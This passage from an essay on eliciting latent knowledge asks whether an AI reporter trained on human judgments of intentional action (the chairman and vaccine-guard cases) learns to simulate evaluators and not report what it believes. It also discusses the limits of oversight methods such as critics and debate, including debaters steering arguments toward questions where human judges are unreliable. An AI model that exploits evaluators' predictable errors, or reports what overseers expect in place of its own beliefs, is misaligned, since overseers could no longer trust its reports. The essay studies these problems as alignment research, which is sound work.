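The direct translator would fix only the first kind of influence. People who read the chairman story already know what he knows and says, so an AI has no hidden fact to add. If the AI has the same beliefs about him as they do, the direct translator and the human simulator apply the same function to the same beliefs and give the same answer. Developers could therefore train a direct translator and still get answers that change with how good or bad the outcome is.

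The reply is the same whether values enter through *c* or through *Answer*, but developers' options differ. If values enter through *Answer*, a reporter could skip that last step and describe the beliefs that go into it. If they are already in the concept, this description would contain them too, and developers would need to find more basic concepts to report.

### If evaluation is part of the concept

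On a competence account, a perfect direct translator should say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally, and both answers would be correct. But someone who took them as a report on his state of mind would wrongly conclude that he had wanted or planned the harm but not the benefit.

Such a translator would also need information about what people think the chairman ought to care about. This is a problem for one approach from the contest, which penalises a reporter for containing information that would help to predict what people believe. The approach assumes that a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator doesn't. The Alignment Research Center rejects the approach because a human simulator could store its model in a scrambled form that is useless for other purposes. If human norms are part of human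 concepts, the penalty could also fall on a direct translator, because it would need some of the same information.

The influence of moral judgments on concepts also makes it harder to teach an AI human concepts before human values. Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. This order makes sense for "diamond" or "camera", but to learn the concept "intentionally", an AI would have to learn some of what people value. It could do so without adopting those values as its own goals.

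Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, makes a related objection to the diamond proposal, which was supposed to let an AI learn human concepts while leaving value judgments to people. He argues that people revise their concepts in sufficiently strange situations, and that their values affect how they revise them. Training questions about plain facts therefore wouldn't show an AI how to extend the concepts to such situations.

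Arbital describes how teaching an AI by example could go wrong. Programmers teach an AI that rocks and shoes are not people and that Alice and Bob are, but never mention a frozen brain that someone hopes to revive. By many simple measures, the brain is more like a rock than like Alice. Someone who cares about not killing people would want the AI to be careful with the brain anyway, but that is hard for the AI to learn from the examples it was given.

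Miles and Arbital mainly discuss unfamiliar cases. If a competence account is right, the experiments show the same dependence on values in very familiar cases, such as a chairman approving a business plan.

The norms for AI systems may not be settled yet. On Pettit and Knobe's threshold account, whether someone harms the environment intentionally depends on how much a person in that position ought to mind the harm. People may have no clear view of how much a vault's control system ought to mind damaging a neighbour's property. As their expectations develop, they might change their answers about whether such a system caused damage intentionally, even if its internal workings stayed the same.

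### If the answers are mistaken

On the bias account, the human answers contain errors, and training would reward a reporter for copying them. The German survey gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Suppose developers collect 100 answers to each version of the chairman story from people like those surveyed, and the correct answer to both is "no". A direct translator that answers "no" both times would differ from about 98 of the 200 answers. A human simulator that gives the majority's answer to each version would differ from only 17. If the correct answer to both were "yes", the direct translator would differ from 102.

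Most training questions would be about other things, but Christiano and colleagues think the margin for error could be small. If a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn direct translation, they would want an error rate well below one in 10,000. If only one question in 500 were about a foreseen side effect, and half of those answers were wrong, those errors alone would bring the overall rate to about one in 1,000.

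In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about when training produces a system that says what its evaluator believes. They call such a system an evaluation simulator because their results cover automated evaluators as well as people. They define honesty as giving the answer the system considers most probable.

The first result is that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" system will be an evaluation simulator. A system is "robustly capable" if it achieves the best possible score on the training objective however circumstances change. When the objective is to agree with an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes, a system can only get the best score by reproducing them. Real systems fall short of this ideal, so a few mistakes need not turn them into evaluation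 simulators.

The second result applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as it would make some in other situations. A training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may then produce the simulator instead of an honest system. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set but miss a subtle flaw in a later one. The training labels would fit both a system that detects faulty code and one that predicts what the engineer will say.

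Friedl and colleagues note that a system may still have an incentive to be honest when its evaluator makes mistakes, if those mistakes are unpredictable. But the side-effect effect is systematic, and a model can predict it just by noticing whether the outcome is good or bad. The gap between harm and help was also wider after finetuning in the small language models that Raimondi and colleagues tested, though nobody has shown that errors in human labels caused this.

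A pragmatic account has similar consequences. Training would treat people's expressions of blame as answers to the question about intention, so a reporter that answered the question literally would still score lower. Friedl and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each question clearly refers to something that both the developers and the AI represent. They acknowledge that without this assumption, even defining an honest answer may be hard.

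### Catching the mistakes

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with errors in training data. One is to penalise a reporter only when people are confident that another answer is better. This would help with borderline cases, but many people would presumably feel confident in their answer about the chairman.

Another of their suggestions, training an AI critic to point out how a human answer might be wrong, is more promising. When someone says that the chairman acted intentionally, the critic could show them the help version and ask whether they would say the same. The experiments with green caps and sailors' knots suggest that people would withdraw some answers. They would stand by others, as most people did about the smoking ban. The critic would catch mistakes that people recognise when they compare cases, but it wouldn't settle whether the remaining differences are errors.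 It would also have to identify which feature of the case to change.

Without such comparisons, human reviewers are unlikely to catch errors that they would make themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a general form of this problem when AI agents do safety research, because training them to satisfy human reviewers concentrates their mistakes among those the reviewers are least likely to notice.

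Developers might also use debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges some of the steps. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a small fraction of the person's judgments. The claim then succeeds only if the argument for it would still hold with a few of those judgments wrong.

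This assumes that errors are rare and that nobody knows where they are. If the bias account is right, about half of the answers about foreseen side effects are wrong, and debaters could steer the argument towards such questions. The post acknowledges that debates may concentrate on questions where people are unusually unreliable. But psychologists have identified many of the questions where values affect people's answers, so developers could avoid them or check them separately.

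*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead describes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling the model how good each one is, and then asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Whether this would remove the asymmetry depends on what makes an evaluator better. Letting people compare the two versions might help, but giving them more information about the chairman may not, because they already know what he foresaw and what he says he cares about. If a competence account is right, even an ideal evaluator would answer the two versions differently, so the method should preserve the difference.

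### A guard who doesn't care

An invented case illustrates the practical consequences. A human guard closes a vault's steel doors to stop a thief. The guard knows that this will also affect the power to a freezer of vaccine next door, but doesn't care what happens to the vaccine. In one version, closing the doors cuts off the freezer's power and the vaccine spoils. In the other, the freezer has already lost power, and closing the doors restores it in time to save the vaccine.

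The owner asks a reporter about the result. The last row of the table gives the answers expected from people, based on the chairman experiments.

| Question | Vaccine spoils | Vaccine survives |
|---|---|---|
| Did the guard expect this result? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the guard trying to bring it about? | No | No |
| Did it depend on closing the doors? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the guard bring it about intentionally? | Yes | No |

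Suppose the owner uses the reporter's answers to decide how severely to discipline the guard. The owner gives four points for knowingly causing a serious loss, and two more if the guard caused it intentionally. If the reporter answers as people do, the guard who doesn't care about the vaccine gets six points. The owner has then counted the loss twice, because it accounts for the first four points and is also the reason the reporter said "intentionally".

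The owner also loses the distinction between malice and indifference, which the extra two points were meant to mark. A guard who hated the laboratory and closed the doors *in order to* spoil the vaccine would get six points too. If the reporter had said only what each guard expected and was trying to do, the indifferent guard would have received four points and the malicious one six.

Even without an AI reporter, people sometimes let an outcome affect their judgments in two ways. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe research by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery on why people punish severe harms more than minor ones. Participants thought that someone who caused a severe harm had been more negligent, but they also recommended harsher penalties than perceived negligence alone could explain.

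The seriousness of a harm can legitimately matter twice. Not caring about a batch of vaccine is worse than not caring about a scratched door, so the owner may reasonably think the guard both has a worse attitude and caused a worse result. But it is a mistake to treat the word "intentionally" as new evidence about the guard's mind when it reflects a judgment the owner has already made about the loss.

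The owner can often avoid the word. *Moral Bookkeeping* (2023) defends a principle much like the one in Knobe's early proposal, that praise for an outcome requires having intended it but blame does not. By that principle, the owner can blame the guard for the loss of the vaccine after learning only that the guard expected it and didn't care. The principle leaves open whether intending a bad outcome makes someone more blameworthy. If it does, the owner needs a way to learn what the guard intended that doesn't depend on how bad the outcome was.

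### What a reporter could say instead

The simplest remedy is for the reporter to answer the first three questions in the table and leave the fourth to the owner. People seem able to make such distinctions when the question allows it, as Guglielmo and Malle found when they offered "knowingly" as an alternative to "intentionally".

This takes longer, and someone who only wants to know whether the guard did it on purpose may find it evasive. More seriously, the separate questions aren't completely free of values either, since judgments of what the chairman knew and wanted show asymmetries too. Developers could reduce the problem by asking more precise questions. They could ask how likely the guard thought it was that the vaccine would spoil, rather than whether the guard knew it would. They could also ask whether the guard would still have closed the doors if the freezer had been on a different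 circuit, rather than whether the guard wanted it to spoil.

Programmers could also train the reporter partly on simulated characters whose beliefs and goals they have set. They could then take the correct answers from the simulation without relying on anyone's judgment. But a reporter trained on simple simulated characters might not understand real people, so they would need to test whether it does.

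Causes are harder to report in this way, because an outcome depends on too many things. A full list of causes for the spoiled vaccine would include the wiring, the thief, the invention of freezers and the fact that nobody unplugged the doors. The reporter needs some standard for choosing which causes to mention.

An AI reporter could therefore state the norm it is using. For the nightly recording, it might say that the false picture depended on both the recording and the theft, and that the theft is "the cause" if the owner is looking for the act that broke a rule. It might also say that the guard spoiled the vaccine intentionally by a standard on which guards ought to avoid such losses. The owner could then ask for the answer under a different norm. If the answer changed while the reported beliefs, aims and dependence stayed the same, the owner would know that the change came from the norm.

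However, the reporter would have to identify the right norm, and people often can't say which one they are using. In the story about the racial identification law in Nazi Germany, participants seemed to judge the executive by a law they presumably thought was evil. The reporter might also state a plausible norm that didn't affect its answer. Developers could test for this by changing the norm in a story and checking whether the answer changes as the stated norm implies it should.

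A third option is to answer according to the values of whoever is asking. If a competence account is right, this gives each person the answer they would give if fully informed. That might suit a private user who wants help thinking through a situation. But the laboratory and the guard's lawyer could then ask the same reporter whether the guard acted intentionally and get opposite answers, each looking like a finding of fact. The reporter would also have to infer people's values, and it could make mistakes or reinforce prejudices like the one Inbar and colleagues detected. If the bias account is right, this option would tailor the error to each user.

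For most purposes, it seems best for a reporter to begin with what people expected, what they were trying to do, and which events depended on which. From this, users can usually decide by their own standards whether to call an act intentional. They couldn't work out from "yes, intentionally" alone whether the guard hated the laboratory or just didn't care. If the user wants it, the reporter can add an ordinary word like "intentional" and state the norm behind it.

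This works less well for the true self. If a liberal and a conservative asked an AI reporter who Mark really is, the reporter could describe his feelings and beliefs and explain how the answer depends on their values, but there might be no further fact about him to report.
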